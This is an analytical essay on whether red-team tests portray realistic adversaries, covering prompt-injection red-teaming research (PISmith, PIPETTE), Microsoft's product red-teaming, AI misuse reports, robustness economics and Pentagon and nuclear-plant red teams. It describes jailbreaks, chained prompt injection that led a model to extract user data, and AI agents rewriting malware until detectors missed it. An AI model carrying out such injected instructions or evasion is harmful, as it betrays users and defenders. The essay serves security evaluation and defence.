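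The cap also made progress look slower. Among models from the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A defender who uses low-budget tests to predict when attackers will manage a 20-hour intrusion would probably prepare too late.

I would not lean heavily on the 14 hours.

In May 2026, AISI said the longest task in the suite was 12 hours long, so unless it has since added longer ones, the estimate extends beyond any task the models attempted. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two of the newest models at that time, solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so a higher cap could reveal little more about them on this suite.

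A budget cap may also understate attackers' abilities more than defenders'. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed runs would have scored with less money. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose with both dollars and tokens. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work, more expensive runs did not necessarily do better, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost. This compares only one benchmark of each kind, so the difference may come from the particular tasks.

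### Automated attackers that repeat one trick

A large budget is of limited use if the attacker spends it on variations of the same attack. This matters for defence as well as measurement, because developers now train models on the attacks that automated red teams find. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a red-teaming model, partly because human red teams couldn't produce enough varied attacks for training.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two automated red teams, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both are language models that write hidden instructions for an AI agent to encounter as it works, and they learn by trial and error, earning a reward whenever the agent obeys. The targets were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, tested on 560 pairs of tasks, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs and produced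 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

He and colleagues then retrained the targets on each collection of attacks. In supervised retraining, the agent learned to copy what it would have done with no attack present. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The researchers then attacked the retrained agents on 40 pairs from a different benchmark, using three methods that were absent from the training. Two of these adapted to the agent's responses and could make about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the success rate of whichever method did best, including results for PIPETTE, the remedy that He and colleagues propose:

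| Target and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced a more vulnerable agent than training on the smaller collection in three of the four settings. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, a news report on the experiment, Zorz (2026) writes that more training attacks left agents easier to hijack. This is true only relative to agents trained on the smaller collection, and doesn't show that training made the agents more vulnerable than they were before.

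Each of the 40 pairs accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 pairs against 11, and the other three gaps are only one or two pairs. If the two collections were equally good, a gap of eight pairs or more would occur about one time in ten, according to a standard test that treats the two sets of results as independent. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more successful attacks make better training data, but much weaker evidence that they make worse data.

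He and colleagues chose pairs on which simple attacks had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in general. They kept the number of pairs small because running both adaptive methods on all 420 available pairs could have taken 209,160 runs per agent.

They attribute the result to both red teams finding a few strategies that worked and reusing them. A repeated strategy earns as much reward as a new one. The designers had tried to encourage variety, but they measured it by wording, so the programs could score well by rephrasing the same attack.

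To check this, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack. An algorithm then reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring components, and another language model scored, from 0 to 1, how well these components accounted for attacks from an outside collection. If a red team kept finding new strategies, its score should have risen during training. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early rounds.

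PIPETTE turns this score into an extra reward:

$$r=s\,(1-e)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $e$ is how well the known strategies explain it. A successful attack that is 90% explained earns 0.1, and one that is 20% explained earns 0.8. The program updates its list of known strategies every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon earns little. PIPETTE's scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and its attacks led to the least vulnerable agent in all four settings. But it also collected more attacks than either rival, so variety may not be the only reason. He and colleagues say they haven't established the cause, and that nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement.

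The full version of PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks. Under the stronger of the two adaptive methods, it cut the attack success rate from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. But the attacker in these tests was rather weak, since it relied on a small model with 4 billion parameters and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Evidence from another defence, Meta-SecAlign, suggests how much this could matter. The attack success rate against it was 12.5% in the same test but 96% in the test by Nasr and colleagues. The two tests differ in more than the attacker, but PIPETTE's low attack success rates still need to be confirmed by someone trying hard to break it.

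Another possible remedy is to let the target learn during the attack. RL-Hammer and PISmith trained against a model that never changed, so a trick that worked once could keep working. According to *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models that were also learning. Once the defenders learn to resist an attack, the attacker has to find a new one. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 and reported several times fewer failures than with the previous model on its hardest test of direct prompt injection.

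### False confidence and defences fitted to the test

People use test results to decide what a system may do. Suppose a company expects 1,000 attempts a year to hijack its AI assistant. If a fixed test puts the success rate at 1%, the company expects ten hijackings and may decide to let the assistant pay invoices. If attackers who adapt succeed 30% of the time, the company will have 300 hijackings of an assistant with access to its money. AISI has a similar concern about dangerous capabilities, because the difference between 5% and 30% could decide whether a model crosses a threshold for extra precautions.

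Testing against a weak adversary can also hide the difference between a good defence and a poor one. He and colleagues compared two defences, PIPETTE and SecOPD, on Qwen3.6-27B. Fixed attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both, 0.48% for PIPETTE and 0.52% for SecOPD. On the 40 selected pairs, however, the stronger adaptive method succeeded 5% of the time against PIPETTE and 30% against SecOPD.

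The problem gets worse when developers train on the attacks they later test on. The score then improves even if the system is no safer against other attacks. Nasr et al. warn against treating any set of attacks as a target. He et al. partly avoided this problem by training on one benchmark and testing on another, though the two share some tools and attacker goals.

Fitting a defence to the test can also make the system less useful. After supervised retraining on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. The best unfamiliar attack still hijacked the model on 15% of the selected pairs.

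## What happens when the assumed adversary is stronger than real attackers, or simply different?

A red team can also give its adversary powers that real attackers lack. If the adversary is simply too strong, the measured attack success rate is too high, and the owner may pay for protection the system doesn't need. Often the adversary is stronger than real attackers in one way and weaker in another. The attacker in a research paper may know every parameter of a model but never try a stolen password, so the test can overstate the risk from attacks that require the parameters and miss the risk from stolen passwords.

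Researchers have complained for years that assumed adversaries differ from real attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues wrote that papers on defending models against altered inputs had mostly considered "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

### How much access do outsiders have?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, checked the complaint with a survey. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered questions about their projects, including what outsiders could reach. The researchers compared the answers with what the six most studied attacks on AI require:

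| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Respondents who gave outsiders that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model performs worse | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Corrupts training data so that a secret trigger causes an error | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Alters an input to fool the model | Inputs and parameters | 4.1% |
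| Evasion, black-box | The same, without seeing inside the model | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing, membership inference | Copies the model, or finds out whether a given record was in its training data | Inputs and outputs | 35–37% |
| Attribute inference | Works out facts about the training data | Parameters | 4.8% |

White-box evasion, which researchers often use to test defences, was possible for outsiders in only about 11 of the 271 cases. Each of the six attacks was possible in at least one case, but Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker.

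Some of the reported mismatches between research and practice are smaller than they look. Eight of eleven studies of black-box evasion needed 100 to 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. But an attacker who needs 1,000 queries can also attack any model that allows more, and 24% of respondents allowed at least that many. Cutting the requirement to 100 queries would raise that share by only about five percentage points. In 13 of 16 poisoning studies, the attacker was assumed to control 10–30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, but up to 30% took more. The assumption is still generous to the attacker, because one attacker would rarely control everything that a company collects from the internet.

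The survey relies on practitioners' own reports of access they knew about, so it can't count stolen models, dishonest employees or badly configured servers. It also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to the chatbots and agents that many companies now use.

One published attack shows how generous assumptions about an attacker can add up. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines an attack on hospital software that looks for staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who opens other records as cover. The attack assumes that this person knows the detection model's parameters, which normally only IT staff could obtain, and has seen a large part of the access log. Even 30% of one week's log is about 24,700 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor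 sees 140 patients in a seven-day week and count one entry for each. That count may be low, but ten entries per patient would still give only 1,400. An attacker with help from the IT department could get the missing information, but could also bypass the detector.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many laboratory attacks, including those on image classifiers described earlier, compute gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, to see whether anyone outside a laboratory does the same. They found no incident that involved gradients.

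A security company then gave the researchers data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers also studied 100 pages that looked like deliberate evasion. The attackers had cropped, masked or stretched company logos, and similar tricks have worked for decades.

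This sample could easily miss a skilled attacker. It contains pages that made the detector uncertain, but someone who used gradients well might make the detector confident that a page was harmless. A finished page also doesn't show how its maker produced it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients and add that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

There is evidence that researchers measure the wrong things when they estimate how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who wants a page online today would probably prefer the third-placed team's method, yet researchers usually count queries and ignore people's time. Of 88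 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none included labour.

Real attackers also have to get past a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the outer ones block large-scale attacks, such as floods of test queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few messages reach. Suppose that each of the three outer layers stops half of all attempts and that a laboratory attack beats the last layer 90% of the time. If the layers fail independently, about 11% of attempts get through.

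### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Other parts of a system can also make an attack easier. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. Simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. For example, a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers wrote the same kind of request on a picture.

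Some of the most effective attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompts in languages rare in training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. In another, they attacked a video-processing service through an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious video file could make the service send requests to internal machines that outsiders couldn't reach. Changing the AI model would not have fixed this flaw. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

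Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams try simple techniques first and attack whole systems, because real adversaries are more likely to do the same. However, their evidence comes from testers who had a hundred products to test, and so had their own reasons to prefer quick methods.

They also tested products without any adversary, for instance by playing a chatbot user in deep distress. They think it is probably worse for a model to produce harmful content for someone who never sought it than for someone who worked to get it. A red team that considers only skilled attackers would not look for this failure.

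### What have attackers done with AI, and to it?

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse of its models in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Most were adding AI to methods they already used. In the hacking cases, the company found no new tactics, and its models refused openly malicious requests. The hackers instead asked for pieces that could have innocent uses, such as code that reads passwords saved in a browser, and probably assembled them elsewhere. A red team that measured only how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) succeed would have missed this approach.

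Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more capable operations, from December 2025 to August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It mounted an adaptive attack on real defences, using AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did.

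Other cases were closer to conventional theft, but on a much larger scale. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. In another case, an attacker stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

These cases mostly concern attacks carried out with AI rather than attacks on AI systems. Anthropic does list prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a model to follow, among the methods of opportunistic criminals. It names LiteLLM and OpenClaw, two programs for running AI models and agents, as targets, but gives no figures for how often criminals try this or succeed.

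AI companies can report only the attackers they detect, and skilled attackers are presumably harder to detect. Suppose 900 simple attackers and 100 experts misuse a model, and the company catches 30% of the simple ones but only 3% of the experts. It will detect 270 simple attackers and three experts. Experts will seem to make up about 1% of the attackers, when the true figure is 10%.

The companies' choice of cases probably has the opposite effect. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". So nobody can use them to estimate the attack mix $p(a)$, and it isn't clear whether they make the average attacker look too weak or too strong.

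Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI could not verify what the hackers who used ChatGPT did outside it, and noted in its February 2026 report that attackers may use several AI models along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with either company, nor does someone who computes gradients on a private copy of a model and sends only the finished attack.

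### What does it cost to prepare for the wrong attacker?

Training a model to resist altered inputs usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) offers a simple model of when this is worthwhile. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of all inputs that are attacks. The paper assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, both of which favour the robust model.

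If every mistake costs the same, the expected cost per input is $(1-p)(1-A)+p$ for the ordinary model and $1-A+z$ for the robust one. The robust model is cheaper when

$$z<Ap$$

If baseline accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

But mistakes rarely cost the same. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a bad loan. An ordinary borrower may repay some of it, or a court may order repayment, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes

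$$z<\frac{kAp}{1-p+kp}$$

The acceptable loss of accuracy rises from 0.95 points to 8.7 when $k$ is 10, and to 48 when $k$ is 100. If attacks are a hundred times rarer, at one input in 10,000, but each costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss falls back to about 0.94 points. The decision therefore depends heavily on how often attacks occur and how much each one costs relative to an ordinary mistake, and most companies don't know either number.

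Training a robust model also costs more, because it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. Suppose this adds \$1 million, every mistake costs \$10, attacks make up 1% of inputs and the robust model loses half a point of accuracy. The robust model saves 4.5 cents per input, so the company needs about 22 million inputs to recover the extra cost.

Raff and colleagues apply their model to nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. They consider only two realistic enough for a typical business to need a robust model, and both are evasion attacks by someone without full knowledge of the model. They think existing tools can largely handle model theft and leaks of training data. They consider all three white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, impractical, partly because anyone with that much access probably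 has easier options. For example, someone who can secretly alter a patient's scan to fool a diagnostic model could change the medical record instead.

Raff and colleagues based the probabilities behind this classification on their own judgement. One of their cases shows that an attacker can get white-box access without a break-in. Researchers took apart an antivirus product from Cylance and found text that its detector associated with harmless programs. When they added such text to malware, the detector let it through. Anyone who could get the product could do the same. Raff and colleagues agree that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

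A case from China also supports their general argument. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition check, and obtained \$77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required fingerprints or registration in person, rather than spending heavily on a face recognition model that was harder to fool.

Unrealistic tests can also discourage useful defences. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 defences against evasion in a widely used IBM toolbox change the model or filter its inputs. A model's owner could also detect and block an account that sends thousands of strange queries. This defence wouldn't help in a test that gives the attacker a private copy of the model, so researchers have little reason to develop it.

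### Why test against the worst case anyway?

A good worst-case result remains valid when attackers improve. Let $W$ be the set of attacks that the test allows and $B$ the set that real attackers can carry out. If $W$ contains everything in $B$, then

$$\max_{a\in B}s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in W}s(a)$$

and this continues to hold as $B$ grows, until attackers find something outside $W$. A test based on last year's attacks offers no such protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes the same point in its conclusion, where Athalye and colleagues write that defences have to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

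elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, use this reasoning openly. They tested about 2,200 configurations of a model that looks for intrusions in network traffic and gave the attacker full knowledge of it, while admitting that outsiders can almost never see or query such a model. Networks with fewer layers and fewer input features were generally harder to fool. If a design withstands an attacker this well informed, they argue, it should do at least as well in practice.

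The argument works only if the tester finds the strongest attack in $W$. elShehaby and Matrawy gave their attacker unrealistic knowledge but ran only three standard gradient attacks, which didn't adapt to the design. The attacks also changed the numbers that describe network traffic, not the traffic itself. *SpacePhish* (2022) warns that an attacker may be unable to produce anything real that matches such numbers. $W$ also leaves out some routes into a system, so a model could withstand every altered input while an attacker got in through an old copy of FFmpeg.

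A tester can still use gradients to find weaknesses faster than real attackers would. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who can't compute gradients, so makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. This attacker needs more attempts but may produce the same kind of malicious file.

More importantly, today's attackers may use simple methods because simple methods work. Bullwinkel and colleagues give this explanation themselves, noting that jailbreaking most models is cheap. Suppose a hand-written attack costs \$5 per attempt and works half the time, or \$10 per success. A gradient attack costs \$2,000 per attempt and works 80% of the time, or \$2,500 per success, so attackers have no reason to use it. If a better filter cuts the hand-written attack's success rate to 0.1%, its cost rises to \$5,000 per success and the gradient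 attack becomes the cheaper option. An attacker who stands to gain \$500 would then give up, but one who stands to gain \$10,000 would switch to the gradient attack. The $p$ in the cost model therefore depends partly on what the defender does. Raff and colleagues accept this, and expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest route if companies strengthen everything else.

AI is probably bringing that day closer. In 2022, it was reasonable to think most criminals lacked the skill to build an automated attack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the expensive part was engineering a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than the mathematical optimisation. The Russian group's agents did this kind of work when they rewrote malware until security products stopped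 detecting it.

Anthropic concludes that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but it can't compare these attackers with similar ones who had no AI to establish how much difference the models made. As of October 2025, OpenAI had found no evidence that its models gave hackers new capabilities, but the models have improved a great deal since then. A lone criminal no longer needs a team of specialists to run a campaign against many victims. The survey and the phishing study, from 2022 and 2023, are therefore weak evidence about what attackers can do now.

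### Choosing an adversary for the decision at hand

A company deciding what to fix this month learns most from a test that simulates attackers like those it already faces. The test should cover the whole product and include stolen passwords, outdated software and simple prompts, and it should limit queries if the real service does. The company can then use the results to set priorities by comparing the likely losses with the cost of each repair. The results don't show that the product is secure against a determined opponent.

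The company needs a worst-case test to support that claim. It also needs one before any decision that it can't easily reverse, or if its opponents have a great deal to gain. According to Raff and colleagues, organizations in this position include governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. If the product fails the test, the company shouldn't use the attack success rate as a forecast of losses in its budget.

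*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, Scale AI, 2025) argues that even a worst-case adversary should have powers that fit the situation. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, attackers have a limited number of queries and the developer can ban them, though tests with full access may still help it build a stronger model. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can download and retrain the model, and a few rounds of training are generally enough to break its safeguards. A red team that spends months crafting prompts for a published model therefore assumes an attacker who is too patient and overlooks the threat of retraining.

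## How well have long-running defence and security programmes portrayed the enemy?

An organisation can choose the right adversary for its test and still portray a weaker one, because the red team lacks staff or the system's owner forbids the most damaging attacks. Few organisations publish enough about their tests for outsiders to notice, but two American programmes are unusually well documented. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has complained for years that it can't field as strong an enemy as it wants. The nuclear power regulator specifies in writing how strong the mock attackers at power plants may be, and in 2003 it set that limit after hearing from the companies that pay for the defences.

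### The Pentagon's cyber red teams

Since fiscal year 2003, on orders from Congress, DOT&E has assessed whether military commands can carry out their missions under cyberattack. It pays red teams to attack the commands' networks, mostly during major exercises. The teams belong to the armed services and defence agencies, and the National Security Agency certifies them. DOT&E also monitors cyber tests of new weapons. The detailed results are secret, but the annual reports discuss fairly openly how good the red teams were.

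In fiscal year 2021, DOT&E compared what intelligence agencies reported about the most advanced attackers with what its red teams could imitate. *Cyber Assessment Program*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for that year, lists the most frequent shortfalls as too little time on the network, limited tools, weak techniques, unrealistic rules of engagement and no plan for a whole campaign. More money would fix some of these, but even a well-funded and skilled red team has to obey the rules of engagement.

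### Too little time

One Army red team worked on more than 200 events in fiscal year 2018. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for that year, the team portrayed the enemy as well as planned in most cases, but in a growing number of events it needed more time to reach its objectives. DOT&E attributed this to improved network defences and too little time for the team to prepare the range of attacks that the portrayed adversary would use. It warned that tests without a fully representative enemy could give commanders and network owners a "false sense of confidence".

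The red team would take longer to break in if defences had improved, which would make the commands safer, or if the attackers were badly prepared, in which case the commands may have been no safer than before. To tell which mattered more, the team could also attack a copy of an older network that nobody had improved. If the team took longer there as well, the attackers had probably become weaker.

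Red teams also get little time on the network, because an exercise or test usually lasts one or two weeks. The attackers in the SolarWinds case, which DOT&E cites as the kind of attack the military has to prepare for, kept their access to commercial networks for months. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of finding a way in on any given day. If the days are independent, like the repeated attempts described earlier, its chance of getting in is 18% over ten days and 97% over 180. A short exercise, like a low token budget, therefore leads testers to count an attacker who would have succeeded later as a failure.

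DOT&E tries to solve this with what it calls persistent cyber operations, in which a red team stays on a network for much longer and searches quietly. It was running a limited number in 2018. By 2021 it was paying for them at six commands, but it conceded that they were more "part-time" than persistent because there weren't enough planners and operators. It expanded the work to three certified red teams in fiscal year 2023, according to that year's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. These teams hand over the access they gain to the red team that plays the enemy in an exercise, so the exercise can begin with the attacker already inside. By 2025, red teams were using access gained through one command to prepare attacks in another command's region. This is more realistic and lets one long operation serve several exercises.

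### Too few skilled people

Time was short partly because there were too few staff. Reviews in 2018 found that the best red teams had more work than they could handle, and some assessments had to go ahead without one. Many of the most experienced members left for commercial jobs that paid better or involved less travel. Those who stayed had neither the time nor the money to develop new tools.

A year later, in *FY19 Cybersecurity*, DOT&E described a "widening gap" between its red teams and hostile states. A few teams imitated enemy malware and methods well, but most could portray only a moderate threat or less, and "none can routinely operate at the advanced nation-state level". Skills at several certified teams had declined so far that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively. It listed only eight certified teams that year, so losing several would be serious. The shortage also affected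 weapons testing. In most of the more than 60 cyber tests DOT&E monitored, which covered 36 weapons and other systems, the attacker was much more limited than an advanced adversary would be.

The pandemic made recruitment harder. In its fiscal year 2022 chapter, also titled *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, DOT&E reported that private companies were offering its best operators high salaries and remote work, and that many were accepting. It asked for much higher pay, faster hiring, more flexible working and automation to reduce the workload. In 2023, it estimated that replacing the people it had lost would take many years and significantly more resources. Meanwhile, demand for red teams kept growing, which put more strain on the remaining operators and made them harder to keep.

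Red teams also lack information, so hiring more people wouldn't solve everything. According to the 2022 chapter, intelligence about advanced adversaries is often so highly classified that assessment teams can't fully imitate them. Even a very skilled team may not know which methods to copy.

A mediocre red team can still be useful. In 2018, DOT&E found that attacks requiring little skill too often threatened to disrupt missions, and in 2022 and 2023 it found the same for fairly simple radio attacks. If a weak attacker can disrupt a mission, a strong one almost certainly can, so these findings don't depend on how well the team portrayed a hostile state.

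The result is much harder to interpret when a weak attacker fails. At two or more commands in 2022, red teams could not break in, or could not move around the network after the command gave them access. DOT&E took this as a sign that the commands had hardened their headquarters networks, and it also reported generally better defences against low- and mid-level threats. That interpretation is plausible, particularly where teams were given access and still could not move around. But the same chapter describes a large gap between the red teams and advanced attackers, so the results do not show that those networks could keep out a hostile state.

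### Too little permission

In 2011, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commands to include realistic cyberattacks in all major exercises. DOT&E reported in 2018 that realistic demonstrations of continuing to fight during a cyberattack were still not routine. In 2019, it said that most exercises and tests didn't allow red teams to cause major disruption, and that it had been reporting this lack of realism for more than a decade.

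DOT&E reported in 2021 that every exercise it joined had a red team, but the officers in charge seldom let the team cause realistic damage because this could spoil the rest of the training. Their reluctance is understandable, since a commander who has assembled ships, aircraft and troops for two weeks doesn't want them to spend half that time waiting for a network to come back, and the team could also harm a live network by accident. But the command then never practises recovering from a serious attack. For example, the red team may show that it could have shut down a supply system, but nobody finds out whether the staff could have managed without it.

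Ten years after the 2011 order, DOT&E reviewed the results. Most exercises now had some sort of cyber adversary, and some commands allowed red teams to stay for longer. But the attacks in most exercises were far milder than an advanced adversary's would be, organisers seldom permitted realistic effects, and training goals still came first. DOT&E concluded that it had limited data on whether forces could carry out their missions under an advanced attack, even though the programme had existed for almost twenty years to answer that question.

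Some commands have since become more willing to face realistic attacks. In 2023, Indo-Pacific Command led a move from training exercises to "mission rehearsals", in which staff practise their real wartime missions under such attacks. DOT&E imitated more advanced adversaries in some of these rehearsals. It has also designed wargames that expose leaders to effects rarely allowed in exercises.

Companies can refuse permission too. The Pentagon increasingly keeps secret data in commercial clouds, but in 2021 and 2022 it couldn't independently test the cloud companies' infrastructure under its contracts with them. Several contractors offered to let military red teams work with the contractors' own red teams. DOT&E welcomed this as a first step but didn't consider it equivalent to an independent test. By 2023, the main cloud contracts and a recent law required independent assessments, but DOT&E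 still reported that limited access had prevented them.

### The position in 2026

DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), records that the programme supported more than 70 events, compared with 54 in 2018. Commands were still cautious about attacks that might disrupt training, but continued to allow controlled ones with little impact. DOT&E listed networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing among the limitations of its weapons tests. It also reported that red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there, and that they needed more resources. These two observations are nearly the same as in 2018, and again leave it unclear how much of the difficulty is due to better defences.

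DOT&E judged six of twelve weapon systems survivable in fiscal year 2025, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. The judgement covers both physical and cyber threats, though most of the 2025 failures were due mainly to cyber weaknesses. The higher rate may not reflect a real improvement. With only twelve systems, a result of six or more would occur by chance about one time in eight even if nothing had improved. A weaker enemy in the tests could also have raised the rate.

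In 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from DOT&E, the office that reports these problems. Even before the cuts, testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against new threats such as cyberattack, according to the previous annual report, which Bertuca (2025) covered in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the cuts and found that the remaining staff had to oversee more programmes, work in areas they didn't know well, or both (*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, Breaking Defense, 2026).

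The number of programmes DOT&E oversees has also fallen sharply. It ranged from 237 to 266 between fiscal years 2021 and 2024, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and DOT&E put it at 173 in September 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, some had ended or merged, and DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed oversight. Staff told GAO about gaps in electronic warfare expertise. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

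DOT&E had defended its work in its own report three months earlier. It wrote that it had remained objective and independent, and that merging some entries had made the list reflect more accurately how it oversaw programmes. DOT&E also plans to study the test workforce after the cuts to find out where expertise is missing. This matters for red-teaming because overseers without the right expertise may not notice when the portrayed enemy is too weak. For example, an overseer with no background in electronic warfare may accept a feeble jammer as realistic.

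DOT&E has the same reason to emphasise shortages of red teams as it does shortages of other test resources, but it has also reported improvements in defence that make its requests look less urgent. Its claims about rules of engagement are easier to trust, because a bigger budget wouldn't persuade commanders to allow more damage. Outsiders can't check the size of the gap between the red teams and real attackers, because the evidence is classified.

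### The assumed attacker at nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has had a written threat model since the late 1970s. This "design basis threat" specifies how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat and their training, weapons and tactics. To test a plant, the NRC usually holds three mock assaults over three days, in which a professional team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material. The team is limited to the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat. The NRC used to test each site every eight years but later switched to every three, an interval that Congress wrote into law (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

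The NRC does not intend the design basis threat to be the worst possible attack. Plants rely on private guards, and a 1967 rule, written with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind, exempts them from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Few people would expect a power company to defeat a foreign army, but the NRC still has to decide how strong an attack it can reasonably expect private guards to repel.

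After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC strengthened the design basis threat, and a new version took effect in April 2003. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes the process. NRC analysts first set aside capabilities more typical of a foreign army than of terrorists. For each remaining capability, they considered which groups had used it, how often, in what kind of country and against how well-guarded a target. They chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells, and rejected a higher number because a bigger group was more likely to be caught beforehand. They also judged that several cells would not necessarily combine against one plant. Intelligence and police officials had no information that contradicted this, but they told GAO that little was known about the threat to nuclear plants.

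### Did cost to the industry influence the NRC?

The analysts then showed a draft to the nuclear industry and others. After hearing their comments, the analysts dropped certain weapons from the list and decided against a larger vehicle bomb that they had considered. The industry had pressed for the removal of some weapons, arguing that they were too expensive to defend against or that only an enemy of the United States would use them. The industry's trade association put spending on extra security since September 2001 at over \$1.2 billion, or about \$18 million for each of the 65 sites.

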